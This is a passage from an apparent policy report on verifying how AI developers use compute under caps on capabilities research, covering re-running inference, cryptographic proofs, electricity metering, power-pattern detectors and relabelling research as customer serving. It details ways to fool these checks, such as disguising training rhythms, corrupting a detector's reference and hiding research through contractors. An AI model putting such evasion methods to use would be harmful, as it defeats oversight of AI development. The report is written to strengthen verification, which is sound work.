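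To check inference, the verifier can feed the prompt and the finished answer through the model together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts this at three to five times the speed of generating the answer one token at a time. Rounding differences between chips can change an occasional word, so the method tolerates small discrepancies. When the verifier used the same random seed as the provider, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits. This matters because a developer could declare the full model, serve customers with a compressed version, and use the saved chip time for research.

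A fixed random seed also helps, because the text itself then has to match what the declared model would have written. Some other methods check only fingerprints of the model's internal state, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could produce the text in another way and calculate the fingerprints afterwards. In the example with ten requests at a time, a developer who did this would claim 39.8 million chip-hours for writing answers but use only 2.3 million to run ready-made text through the model and get the fingerprints.

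Cankaya aims for an exact match. In the experiments, most models gave bit-for-bit identical results when the verifier knew the chip type, weights, software, division of work between chips, and batch size. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Because batch size affects the rounding, checking for an exact match can also test whether the developer declared the right batch size, which would help expose research requests slipped into customers' batches. The test can miss a false declaration because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give the same result, and some newer software, such as DeepSeek-V4's, removes the effect of batch size altogether. A regulator could require developers to use software that preserves this effect.

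A failed match doesn't prove cheating, because a hardware fault or a bug in the verifier's software can produce the same mismatch as a false record, as Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper recommends testing the system for common false alarms first, and agreeing on a series of further disclosures that ends with a finding of either error or intent.

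Re-running also says little about whether the original job was worth doing or how long it had to take. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to inflate a declaration:

- A developer could claim the same job several times. The verifier can search for near-duplicates and expect the developer to reuse stored results.
- It could submit code containing useless operations that it never actually ran. The verifier would have to find them by examining the code, which the group considers the hardest of the three problems.
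- It could declare answers that a cheaper method can predict. The verifier can ask for the model's intermediate results as well as the text.

Efficient developers already use a legitimate version of the last trick, called speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. The output can be the same as if the large model had written every token itself, but it takes less time. A re-run could therefore reproduce the output without revealing that the developer had claimed too many chip-hours. Developers should declare whether they used such methods, and verifiers should include them in their speed tests.

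### What re-running costs

Checking a sample of inference requests takes little compute. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active weights, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do this in less than three hours. OpenRouter's daily traffic would take about 100,000 times as much arithmetic on such a model. A sample of 3,200 requests would probably catch a developer that falsified one record in a thousand, however many requests it served. The verifier could even use ordinary processors that imitate the chips' rounding. Three would have enough raw speed to check the sample within a day, but imitating the rounding would probably multiply the work at least tenfold.

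Cryptographic proofs take much more computing time but don't require the verifier to hold the model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a faster system called FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify rules on pacing AI development. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that proofs for Llama 4 Maverick take 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

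At 110 tokens a second, proving the same 3,200 requests would take about 48 H100-hours, which is negligible for a large developer. Proving all 600 trillion tokens in the example would take about 1.5 billion chip-hours, or four and a half times the fleet's capacity, so proofs are practical only for samples. A proof can show that the declared model produced an answer but, like re-running, it can't show how many chip-hours the answer took or what else the chips were doing.

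Checking training takes more compute than checking customer requests because each piece to be repeated is larger. The developer can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training, and the verifier can choose two neighbouring ones and repeat the training between them. If the run of 8.4 million chip-hours were divided into 1,000 equal stretches, each would take 8,400 chip-hours to repeat. Checking ten would take 84,000 chip-hours, or 1 percent of the original compute, while checking thousands of customer requests takes only a few chip-hours. Shorter stretches would take less compute to check but require more saved checkpoints. Training is also harder to reproduce exactly, since the backward pass more often uses routines that perform operations in an unpredictable order. Some leading developers already use versions that avoid this.

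A dishonest developer might also submit training code that copies finished weights hidden in the training data. Repeating the stretch would then give the right result even though no learning took place. The verifier can counter this by requiring a random order for the training data and checking that the code adjusts the weights step by step. Baker and colleagues warn that these defences have had only limited testing.

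The verifier can re-run only what the developer has kept. Storing the data costs about 0.01 percent as much as the inference, or less, but some customers don't allow it. In the earlier example of zero data retention, the verifier would have no text for re-running 25.5 million chip-hours of customer serving. Developers could keep the data for only a few days, or large customers could store their own records and supply them on request. Otherwise, for that traffic, the verifier would have to rely on token counts and speed tests, which leave the most room for hidden work.

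*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes limiting what information can leave the chips instead of accounting for every hour they run. A device controlled by the verifier would record all traffic, and the developer would have to show that permitted work predicts randomly chosen outputs. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the outputs can carry. This could make it impractical to extract a newly trained model or a large dataset from servers that the developer says only handle customer requests. But an experiment's useful result may be a single number, such as the setting that worked best, and a developer could hide that in very little traffic.

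## Checking the declaration against electricity use

A developer can hide research in chip time that it declares idle, or on chips that it never declares. Either way, the chips use electricity, and a busy chip draws far more than an idle one. A verifier can therefore check the declaration against readings from its own meters. In this section, chip-hours are the hours when chips were available, divided into busy and idle time.

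### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity enters a data centre through its grid connection. Transformers and backup supplies turn some of it into heat before it reaches the servers, and the cooling equipment uses some too. Inside each server, the AI chips share the remaining power with ordinary processors, memory, network links and fans.

The standard measure of these overheads is power usage effectiveness (PUE). *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a site's total electricity use divided by what the computing equipment draws at the plug. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling and losses for every kilowatt-hour the servers use. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so a developer that replaces them with liquid cooling can raise its PUE while using less electricity overall.

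The table shows what a verifier could learn at each level of a site with 100,000 H100s in servers of eight.

| Meter position | Number needed | What the readings can establish | Equipment and intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A few | The most electricity the site could have used from the grid | Standard meters, no access to servers |
| Cooling and power equipment | One per branch | The actual overheads, instead of an assumed PUE | Access to plant rooms |
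| Server | 12,500 | Which servers were busy, and for how long | Access to server halls, sealed meters, cameras |
| Chip | 100,000 | Which chips were busy and, with fast sensors, what type of job they ran | Possibly redesigned servers, and readings that may expose secrets |

Baker and colleagues expect finer measurements to leave less room for error, because they include less power used by other equipment, which the verifier has to subtract. But measuring single chips precisely may require a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Fast readings can also reveal confidential information. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier work that used physical traces of this kind to recover a model's structure, its weights and users' text.

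To limit this risk, inspectors could read the meters on site under the developer's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and the developer could open a random sample of meters to look for unauthorised functions. The inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and check that the site's cooling equipment matches its metered power.

Meters at two levels can be checked against each other, since the power entering a branch has to equal the power leaving it plus losses. Power drawn through an unmetered cable would appear as a gap between the two totals. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) tested this on data from the Caltech campus. The meters on either side of a transformer there agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, though their rated accuracy was 0.5 percent.

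### One site over 14 days

Suppose the invented developer owns the 100,000 H100s and declares them busy 93 percent of the time and idle 7 percent, as in the illustrative fleet. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s. It drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a model based on Llama 2. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts, but it never drew more than 8.48 kilowatts, even in a stress test of all its processors.

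The calculation below uses those figures and assumes a PUE of 1.2. It leaves out storage and the network equipment between servers.

| Part of the site | Average power (megawatts) | Energy in 14 days (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy servers (93%) | 92.1 | 30.9 |
| Idle servers (7%) | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Cooling and losses | 18.7 | 6.3 |
| **Site total** | **112.4** | **37.8** |

If the site meter recorded 38.5 gigawatt-hours, the developer would have to explain about 0.7 gigawatt-hours. After subtracting overheads, that is enough to keep 2,400 of the chips declared idle busy for the whole fortnight, which would supply 0.8 million chip-hours, a third of the idle time declared for the site. The same energy could instead power 1,800 H100s that are missing from the inventory. The site total can't show which of these happened, or whether the declared jobs drew more power than expected.

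A reading of exactly 37.8 wouldn't prove the declaration true either, because an error in the verifier's assumptions could hide extra chips. A busy H100 and its share of the server use about 333 kilowatt-hours in two weeks, excluding cooling. The next table shows how many H100s each error could hide, which is the energy it could hide divided by that figure.

| Error | Energy hidden (gigawatt-hours, before cooling) | Extra H100s it could power |
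|---|---|---|
| Cooling and losses 2% lower than declared | 0.13 | 380 |
| Site meter reads 0.5% too low | 0.16 | 470 |
| PUE 2% lower than declared (1.176, not 1.2) | 0.64 | 1,900 |
| Busy servers draw 5% less than assumed | 1.5 | 4,700 |
| Verifier assumes the rated 10.2 kilowatts | 8.9 | 26,800 |

A 2 percent error could therefore conceal 380 chips if it is in the overhead energy, or 1,900 if it is in the PUE. Ten such sites with the larger error could hide 6.5 million chip-hours a fortnight, about 13 percent of what the developer could use for capabilities research under a 15 percent cap. Metering the cooling equipment would remove most of this error.

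The assumption about how much power busy servers draw is harder to fix. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier on the same server, the server drew a median of 4.68 or 6.26 kilowatts, depending on how many images it processed at once. If the busy servers at the example site averaged 7.5 kilowatts instead of 7.92, all 100,000 chips could have worked the entire fortnight without changing the site total. Newkirk and colleagues' model, which predicts a server's power from the number of operations it performs, had an average error of 11.4 percent. Some of that error would cancel out over thousands of jobs, but a bias the developer created deliberately would not.

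Server meters avoid much of this problem. If the developer says a server was idle and its meter shows 5 kilowatts, the verifier can spot the discrepancy without knowing the exact power of every other job. Chip meters distinguish idle from busy even more clearly. In Vercellino, Willard and colleagues' *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), an H100 averaged 72.5 watts when idle and reached a mean peak of 696 watts in a stress test, nearly ten times as much. The whole server that Latif and colleagues measured used about four times as much power when training as when idle, because its other parts use power even when the chips have no work.

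### Generators, batteries, power caps and newer chips

A meter at the grid connection does not measure electricity that the site generates itself. One 10-megawatt generator running for the fortnight could supply another 8,400 H100s, including their cooling. The verifier would need a meter on every generator, including backup units, and could compare the readings with fuel deliveries.

Batteries mostly move consumption from one time to another. If the developer charged a 100-megawatt-hour battery before the period and emptied it during the period, the developer could run about 250 extra H100s without drawing more from the grid. Recharging the battery would add that energy to a later reading. The verifier can correct for this by recording how full the battery is at the start and end of each period.

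An operator can set a power cap, which limits how much electricity a chip may draw. The chip then runs more slowly but usually uses less energy per operation. A developer could cap the power of its declared jobs and use the saved electricity for hidden ones, keeping the site total unchanged. If the declared jobs took longer, fewer chip-hours would be left for the hidden ones, so the verifier should compare power readings with how long the jobs ran.

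Newer chips can do more work with the same electricity. According to Parshall, a liquid-cooled server with four GB200 chips has a rated power of about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly half the H100's figure. If the developer secretly replaced 10,000 H100s with GB200s of the same total rated power, it would gain more than 9,000 H100-equivalents, and the electricity bill would barely change. Serial-number checks would detect the replacement more easily than a power meter would.

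### Looking for undeclared sites

Parshall would search electricity grid data to find data centres that a developer doesn't declare. The smallest case is a group of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Including cooling, the group would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 average American homes.

Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility BC Hydro compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

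Chips behind a large customer's meter are harder to find. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, though Parshall assumes that a host would need to use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips to avoid suspicion. Adding 16 H100s would make little difference to the invented developer. A hidden site with 20,000 would add 2 percent to its fleet, but would draw about 32 megawatts. Parshall counts roughly fifty US industrial sites large enough to conceal that load, few enough to inspect them all. About half of them generate their own electricity, which the grid analysis doesn't cover. A developer could also divide the chips among many smaller hosts, which would give inspectors more places to search.

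### Converting power into operations

A verifier might want to know how much computation the chips did, as well as how long they were busy. In principle it can calculate this from the chips' energy use:

**operations = (energy used − overhead energy) ÷ energy per operation**

Overhead energy here includes the energy the chip uses no matter what work it does. Baker and colleagues would repeat the calculation from moment to moment, using temperature and other readings to estimate the chip's efficiency. The energy per operation is the uncertain part of the calculation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured it on Nvidia A100s, which are a generation older than the H100, while changing one condition at a time.

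| Condition | Highest energy per operation relative to lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times |
| Values of the numbers | 1.9 times |
| Clock speed and voltage | About 1.5 times (estimated, not measured) |
| Where in memory the numbers are | 1.04 times |

Longer numbers need more circuitry, so a 32-bit multiplication uses much more energy than an 8-bit one. The values being multiplied also affect energy use, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage by 10 percent therefore lowers the energy by 19 percent.

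Memory had a small effect because the test reused each number many times. Fetching a number from the chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the processor. Generating text requires many fetches from main memory for little arithmetic, so memory would probably have a much larger effect on research agents' inference.

Across all the tests, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, so one kilowatt-hour could power between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Knowing the number format narrows the range, but the total energy still puts little limit on hidden work. In the worst case, a verifier that knew only the energy and the format of the declared job couldn't rule out hidden operations equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity in that format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden job might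 use a faster format. This is a theoretical upper limit, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

The limit falls to 34 percent if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips and measures the energy. It falls to 7.1 percent if hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a language model tested in the study, and to 5.9 percent with a better estimate of overhead energy. All three figures assume that the verifier knows the clock speed, but no trusted method of reading it is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work leaves the limit near 100 percent. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions, but the researchers haven't tested this. The results also come from individual A100s, and nobody has extended them to a full site.

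Energy use is therefore better evidence of whether chips were busy than of how many operations they performed. In Latif and colleagues' tests, training the image classifier with larger batches took 30 kilowatt-hours instead of 123 for the same number of passes through the data. Even a correct count of operations would be weak evidence of how much useful research was done.

### Recognising training from its power pattern

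Changes in power use over time can reveal the type of job. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then draw less power while they exchange results, a cycle that often repeats about once a second. Customers' requests arrive at different times, so serving them produces a less regular pattern of power use.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a site meter. Their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Most smart meters at American businesses record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so the verifier would need a different meter.

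The simulated operator could also disguise the rhythm. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of those runs within a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed for the same training result. A battery that smoothed out the swings would be a more serious problem because it wouldn't slow training. Kimpson and colleagues would place a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. Their simulated inference hasn't been compared with real traces, and some ordinary serving may also have a rhythm.

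Gargiulo and Kulp tested a chip-level sensor by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and making 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and non-AI work. Their classifier separated the three with 97 percent accuracy, including on language models it hadn't seen before. The step in which training adjusts a model's weights was the easiest to recognise. Four methods of disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. A separate rule for spotting weight adjustments raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

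The chip's own sensors can supply similar readings without a probe, but the operator controls the software they depend on and could forge the readings or replay old ones. An external probe avoids this problem but requires access to the hardware and probably continuous supervision.

Kimpson's November 2026 experiment recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours. The detector learned only from permitted work because a verifier can't collect examples of every way to disguise prohibited training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows of such training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference. These episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds.

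The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how often real customer traffic would cause false alarms. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, because the detector was in alarm nearly all the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work.

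The detector's accuracy depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work, known as the reference. When idling was missing from the reference, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of idle time, which would at least alert the verifier to the mistake. A corrupted reference was more dangerous. If the operator ran training while the verifier was recording supposedly permitted work, the detector could later miss hidden training and raise no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would think the system was working perfectly.

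Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording of the reference and later run known training jobs to check that the detector still responds. These test jobs should resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might, because a damaged detector can still catch obvious training. The reference also has to cover several days. With a short reference made from a single day's text generation, the detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of text generation on other days.

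The experiment used a model with 168 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the disguises weren't tuned to defeat this detector. A developer serving many models would need a much larger reference.

### A customer's request and an agent's request

None of these tests can distinguish inference for research from inference for customers, because the same prompt to the same model, with the same settings, draws the same power whoever sent it. An agent's typical mix of long prompts and short answers might leave a recognisable pattern, but that wouldn't show the work was research, because customers run agents too.

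If the invented developer declared 20 million chip-hours of internal inference as customer serving, its electricity use wouldn't change. A detector like Kimpson's would also have nothing unusual to flag, because the chips would be doing the same kind of work as in its reference.

Power meters could make it harder to train models on chips that the developer says are serving customers. They would be less useful for detecting reinforcement learning, because a model produces its rollouts, the attempts it learns from, through inference. If the developer generated the rollouts on the serving chips and updated the weights on other chips, the serving chips' power use would show no sign of training.

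## Moving chips between customers and research

Electricity meter readings don't show whether a request came from a customer or a research agent. A cap on research therefore depends on rules about who may send work to the serving chips and what happens to the output. A developer that wants to exceed its cap could draw on a lot of serving compute. In Dean and Larsen's paced example, customers get 51 percent of an invented developer's fleet and capabilities research gets 20 percent. Chip-hours here are H100-equivalent hours in use, unless described as spare, and percentages are shares of the 336 million chip-hours available to that developer each fortnight.

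### Why one fleet does both jobs

A developer's staff often use the same models and coding agents as its customers. If a model is already in a chip's memory, the chip can handle a request from either group, so switching takes no time. Loading a different model takes longer. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a server reading 5 gigabytes a second would load in a little over three minutes. Large training runs are harder to start on chips set up to serve models, because they need thousands of chips with fast links between them.

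Changing the size of the fleet takes much longer. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare the company to an airline, which pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic can also buy compute at short notice, but at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. It spent $5 billion on such purchases in the third quarter of 2026. These prices give developers a strong reason to keep every chip busy.

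Suppose the invented developer's customers need 510,000 H100-equivalents on average, with demand swinging evenly between 640,000 in the afternoon and 380,000 at night. If the developer reserved enough chips for the afternoon peak, an average of 130,000 would be spare. In a shared fleet, researchers can use that spare capacity, which over a fortnight comes to 43.7 million chip-hours, or $87 million at $2 per chip-hour.

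Little public evidence shows how often developers move chips between customers and research. On ChinaTalk, Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, wondered whether companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader replied that leading developers set each research team's compute budget in advance, and that teams queue enough experiments to use nearly all of it. If so, developers may move chips less freely than Heim supposed. But a queue of experiments would also make it easy to use any chips that customers leave idle.

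Daily swings in customer demand may be getting smaller. In *The Compute Crunch*, saanyaojha describes demand from chatbots as bursty and demand from agents as persistent, because agents keep planning, retrying and calling other software. If customers' agents work through the night, fewer of the chips that serve customers will be free for research.

### How research can pass as customer serving

A developer could give an affiliate or contractor an ordinary customer account. The AI Futures Project describes an outside company that generates synthetic data or reinforcement-learning rollouts and sends the graded results back to the developer. The developer's log would accurately show customer serving, an account and perhaps a paid invoice.

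The contractor could easily send the results back. Suppose it used 17.1 million chip-hours, a tenth of what the developer uses to serve customers. If it ran the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, with each server handling 100 requests at a time, it could generate about 120 trillion tokens. If it kept the best 1 percent, the text would take up about 5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

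Ordinary customers' conversations can also help research, so Dean and Larsen count traffic that a developer trains on toward capabilities. This data has become more valuable as training has changed. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training took up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data and on distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

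These methods can form a loop in which a developer lets a model work on a problem for a long time, trains a new model to reach the same answer faster, and then repeats the process with the new model. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes this as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. If the long runs come from customer traffic, customers pay for part of the loop. A developer can also learn from customers without training on their text, for example by serving two versions of a model and seeing which one customers prefer. Dean and Larsen's definition doesn't make clear whether such a test counts.

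A developer can also use another company's model for its research. Suppose two developers each buy 17 million chip-hours of inference from the other. Each truthfully reports the sale as customer serving, the payments cancel out, and neither counts the research toward its own cap. They don't have to plan this, since each may prefer the other's coding agent for some tasks. Lifland points out that rules restricting which models a company may use for research can be evaded the same way. Auditors would have to check that the company isn't using rivals' models and isn't bringing in research done by its own models outside the company.

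A company can get around a cap in this way, or by misclassifying research, without deceiving anyone. Dean and Larsen call this "Goodharting", meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a team whose internal queue is full might switch to a rival's model just to finish its work. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is using neither workaround. That would give managers a reason to look for them, but the statement would need to specify what counts as outside research.

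If the developer logs chips by their usual purpose instead of by job, it could also declare all 640,000 chips as customer serving around the clock and run experiments on them at night without counting them as research. The spare serving capacity of 43.7 million chip-hours equals 65 percent of the 67.2 million that a 20 percent cap allows for research.

### What a tenth of customer serving is worth

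If a tenth of the 51 percent for customers is really used for research, the true research share is 20 + 5.1, or about 25 percent. The developer gets 84.3 million chip-hours for research instead of 67.2 million. The table applies the same calculation to other limits. For the 15 percent cap, it assumes that 70 percent of the compute freed from research goes to customers, roughly as in Dean and Larsen's paced example.

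| Limit | Declared research | Declared customer serving | True research share | Increase in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 19% | 67.9% | 3% |
| 20% cap | 20% | 51% | 25.1% | 26% |
| 15% cap | 15% | 55% | 20.5% | 37% |
| 70% and 25% minimums | 5% | 70% | 12.0% | 140% |

Relabelling research as customer serving matters more under a strict limit because the developer starts with less research compute and has more customer serving to hide research in.

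The one-tenth figure is an assumption, but it seems reasonable given Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosures. Before pacing, customer traffic uses 21 percent of the fleet, and 2 of those 21 points, or about a tenth, feed back into training. In the blog version of their paced example, only about 1 point in 52 does, judging from the rounded shares. If developers kept reusing a tenth of their traffic as serving grew, about 5 percent of the fleet would feed back into training.

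The effect on research agents could be proportionally larger than the effect on total research compute. If the developer divided its research compute as it did before the cap, about 20 million of the 67.2 million chip-hours would go to agents' inference. Running agents on another 17.1 million chip-hours in the serving pool would nearly double that.

### Matching tokens to revenue

Research that no customer pays for should show up as tokens without matching revenue. The developer already counts tokens to bill its customers, so an auditor can easily compare the serving logs with invoices and bank receipts.

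*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that is estimated to have gone to serving customers. Revenue was about $16.2 billion, judging from Strauss and O'Reilly's figures, so each dollar of serving compute brought in more than $5. At that rate, an outside customer using a tenth of the serving compute would have paid about $1.6 billion for computing that cost Anthropic less than $300 million.

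An affiliate would find this hard to imitate because group accounts leave out sales between companies under common control, so the affiliate's tokens would have no matching revenue. A contractor's payments would appear as revenue, but the developer would probably have to return the money as fees. An auditor could look for this by checking whether any of the developer's largest customers are also its suppliers.

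The check works best for customers who pay by the token. Suppose they account for 60 percent of the invented developer's serving, subscribers for 25 percent and free users for 15 percent. The auditor can't match tokens to individual payments for subscribers and free users, who together use 68.6 million chip-hours. The developer could hide 17.1 million chip-hours of research in that usage, though it would have to explain why these users appeared so active.

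Total revenue is a poor substitute for individual bills. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent and its compute costs rose 64 percent. In the third quarter, revenue rose 47 percent and compute costs rose 77 percent. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore rose by about half and then fell by about a sixth. These costs include research and the expensive short-term purchases, so the changes don't suggest that anything was hidden. But they are large enough to mask a transfer of a tenth of the compute used to serve customers.

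Sales through cloud companies also make revenue harder to compare. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its filing doesn't show how much it earns through each. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, after a figure of about $70 billion had circulated among investors. The investors had raised OpenAI's figure because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, includes sales through cloud partners. An auditor comparing the two companies would have to apply the same rule to both.

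Anthropic's filing also omits token volumes, revenue per token, and how much of its contracted capacity is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI developers to report volumes, prices and costs using a common definition of a token, much as US oil and gas producers report theirs. They propose this to help investors, but a regulator could use the same figures. Publishing them might expose a developer's prices to competitors, so the developer could give the detailed figures only to its auditor.

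### Asking customers to confirm their use

Financial auditors often write to a company's customers to confirm what those customers owe. An auditor of a research budget could ask customers how many tokens they used and whether they supply anything to the developer. If the auditor chose accounts in proportion to the compute they use, it would mostly check the largest ones, and the developer would find it hard to maintain a fake customer.

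A contractor doing research for the developer would truthfully confirm its token use, so the auditor also needs to know what the work was for. Anthropic's cryptographic proofs show which model produced a response, but not why someone requested it. For large accounts, the auditor could examine contracts and payments in both directions between the developer and the customer. But some customers would object to revealing confidential work, and checking millions of small accounts this way would cost too much.

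Even genuine customers may not know who ultimately uses the model. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models in China. A reseller working for a developer could similarly confirm its total use but hide that the users were the developer's own contractors. The auditor could require large resellers to identify their customers, but that would add costs for legitimate businesses.

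### Banning the use of outside data

The AI Futures Project proposes banning training on customer data and buying AI-generated data. These bans would make customer traffic much less useful for research. The auditor also would not have to estimate how much each conversation contributed to a new model, because any customer text in a training dataset would be a violation.

But developers also learn about their models' failures from customer conversations. A complete ban could stop them from using those conversations to train misuse classifiers, unless the rule made an exception for safety. Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by counting the original serving hours toward research, but their approach requires reliable records of where training data came from, including data the developer has paraphrased.

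A ban on purchases would be difficult to define because human contractors use AI too. Someone writing a training example might ask a model for a first draft, and text collected from the web includes a growing amount of AI writing. A narrower ban could cover only datasets made mostly by AI and require contractors to disclose their tools.

It would also be hard to enforce. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attempts to copy models through their services may be simple to stop, but that companies have more difficulty preventing the purchase of conversations from third parties. An auditor would have much the same difficulty detecting such purchases by an American developer.

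The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower protections and staff interviews might be enough to verify compute use if the penalties were harsh. It would still prefer auditors who had as much access as trusted employees and could check both what customers use and what the company trains on.

### Counting purchased inference against the buyer's cap

A regulator could allow developers to buy research inference but count it toward their caps. This would stop two companies from increasing their research by buying from each other. The same rule could cover contractors' compute whenever the work is for the developer.

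Spending alone is a poor guide to how much compute the buyer used. If the invented developer spent $50 million a fortnight at list prices that work out to $3 to $10 per chip-hour, it would have bought 5 million to 16.7 million chip-hours, or 7 to 25 percent of its allowance under a 20 percent cap. The seller's job log would give a much better figure. The seller could send each large customer's chip-hours to the customer's auditor without telling the customer how many chips its requests needed.

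This works less well when the seller is a small company, or a foreign one outside the reporting system. For those sellers, the regulator could use a deliberately high estimate of chip-hours per dollar. This would overstate how much compute honest buyers had used, but they could avoid the problem by choosing sellers that report.

Counting chip-hours also leaves out some of what the buyer gains. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) include distillation and model reuse among the loopholes in laws based on training compute. If a developer trains a small model on the answers of a competitor's large one, it benefits from the large model's training as well as from the inference that produced the answers. A research cap that counted only the inference would omit the benefit from that training.

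### Keeping customers and research on separate chips

With separate pools, the developer would assign each server either to customers or to research. The customer servers would reject requests from internal accounts, and an auditor could check which accounts they accept. The developer couldn't mix research requests into customers' batches or run experiments on idle customer servers at night.

In the earlier example, separate pools would leave an average of 130,000 H100-equivalents without customer work. To keep its other uses at the same level, the developer would need that many more chips, which would cost about $2.3 billion a year. It could recover some of this by selling overnight capacity at a discount to customers who can wait. It could also use the spare chips for safety research, but the auditor would then have to check whether that work was really about safety.

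A cheaper rule would let a developer move servers between pools only at fixed times, such as once a week, and require it to record each move. The developer could still respond to long-term changes in demand but couldn't move chips every day. Separate pools are probably worth the cost for a company's newest chips, which would add the most to its research. A developer could keep sharing its older chips if its job logs were checked more closely.

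Separate pools don't stop research through a customer account. A contractor's requests would go to the serving pool like any other customer's, so the auditor would still have to check customers and data purchases.

### Facilities restricted to inference

A stricter approach is to make training impractical at the sites that serve customers. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored chips only run inference from permitted models. A verifier could rerun a sample of the work or require cryptographic proofs, and also check for undeclared computation.

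One measure is to limit how much data a server can send or receive, because training usually exchanges far more data than serving text does. In the earlier example, eight H100s handling 100 requests at once write about 16,000 tokens a second, or roughly 64 kilobytes of text, and receive about nine times as much in prompts. A limit of 1 megabyte a second in each direction would allow for both, but sending out 70 gigabytes of updated weights would take more than 19 hours. Images and video would need a higher limit, and a developer could compress the updates to send them faster.

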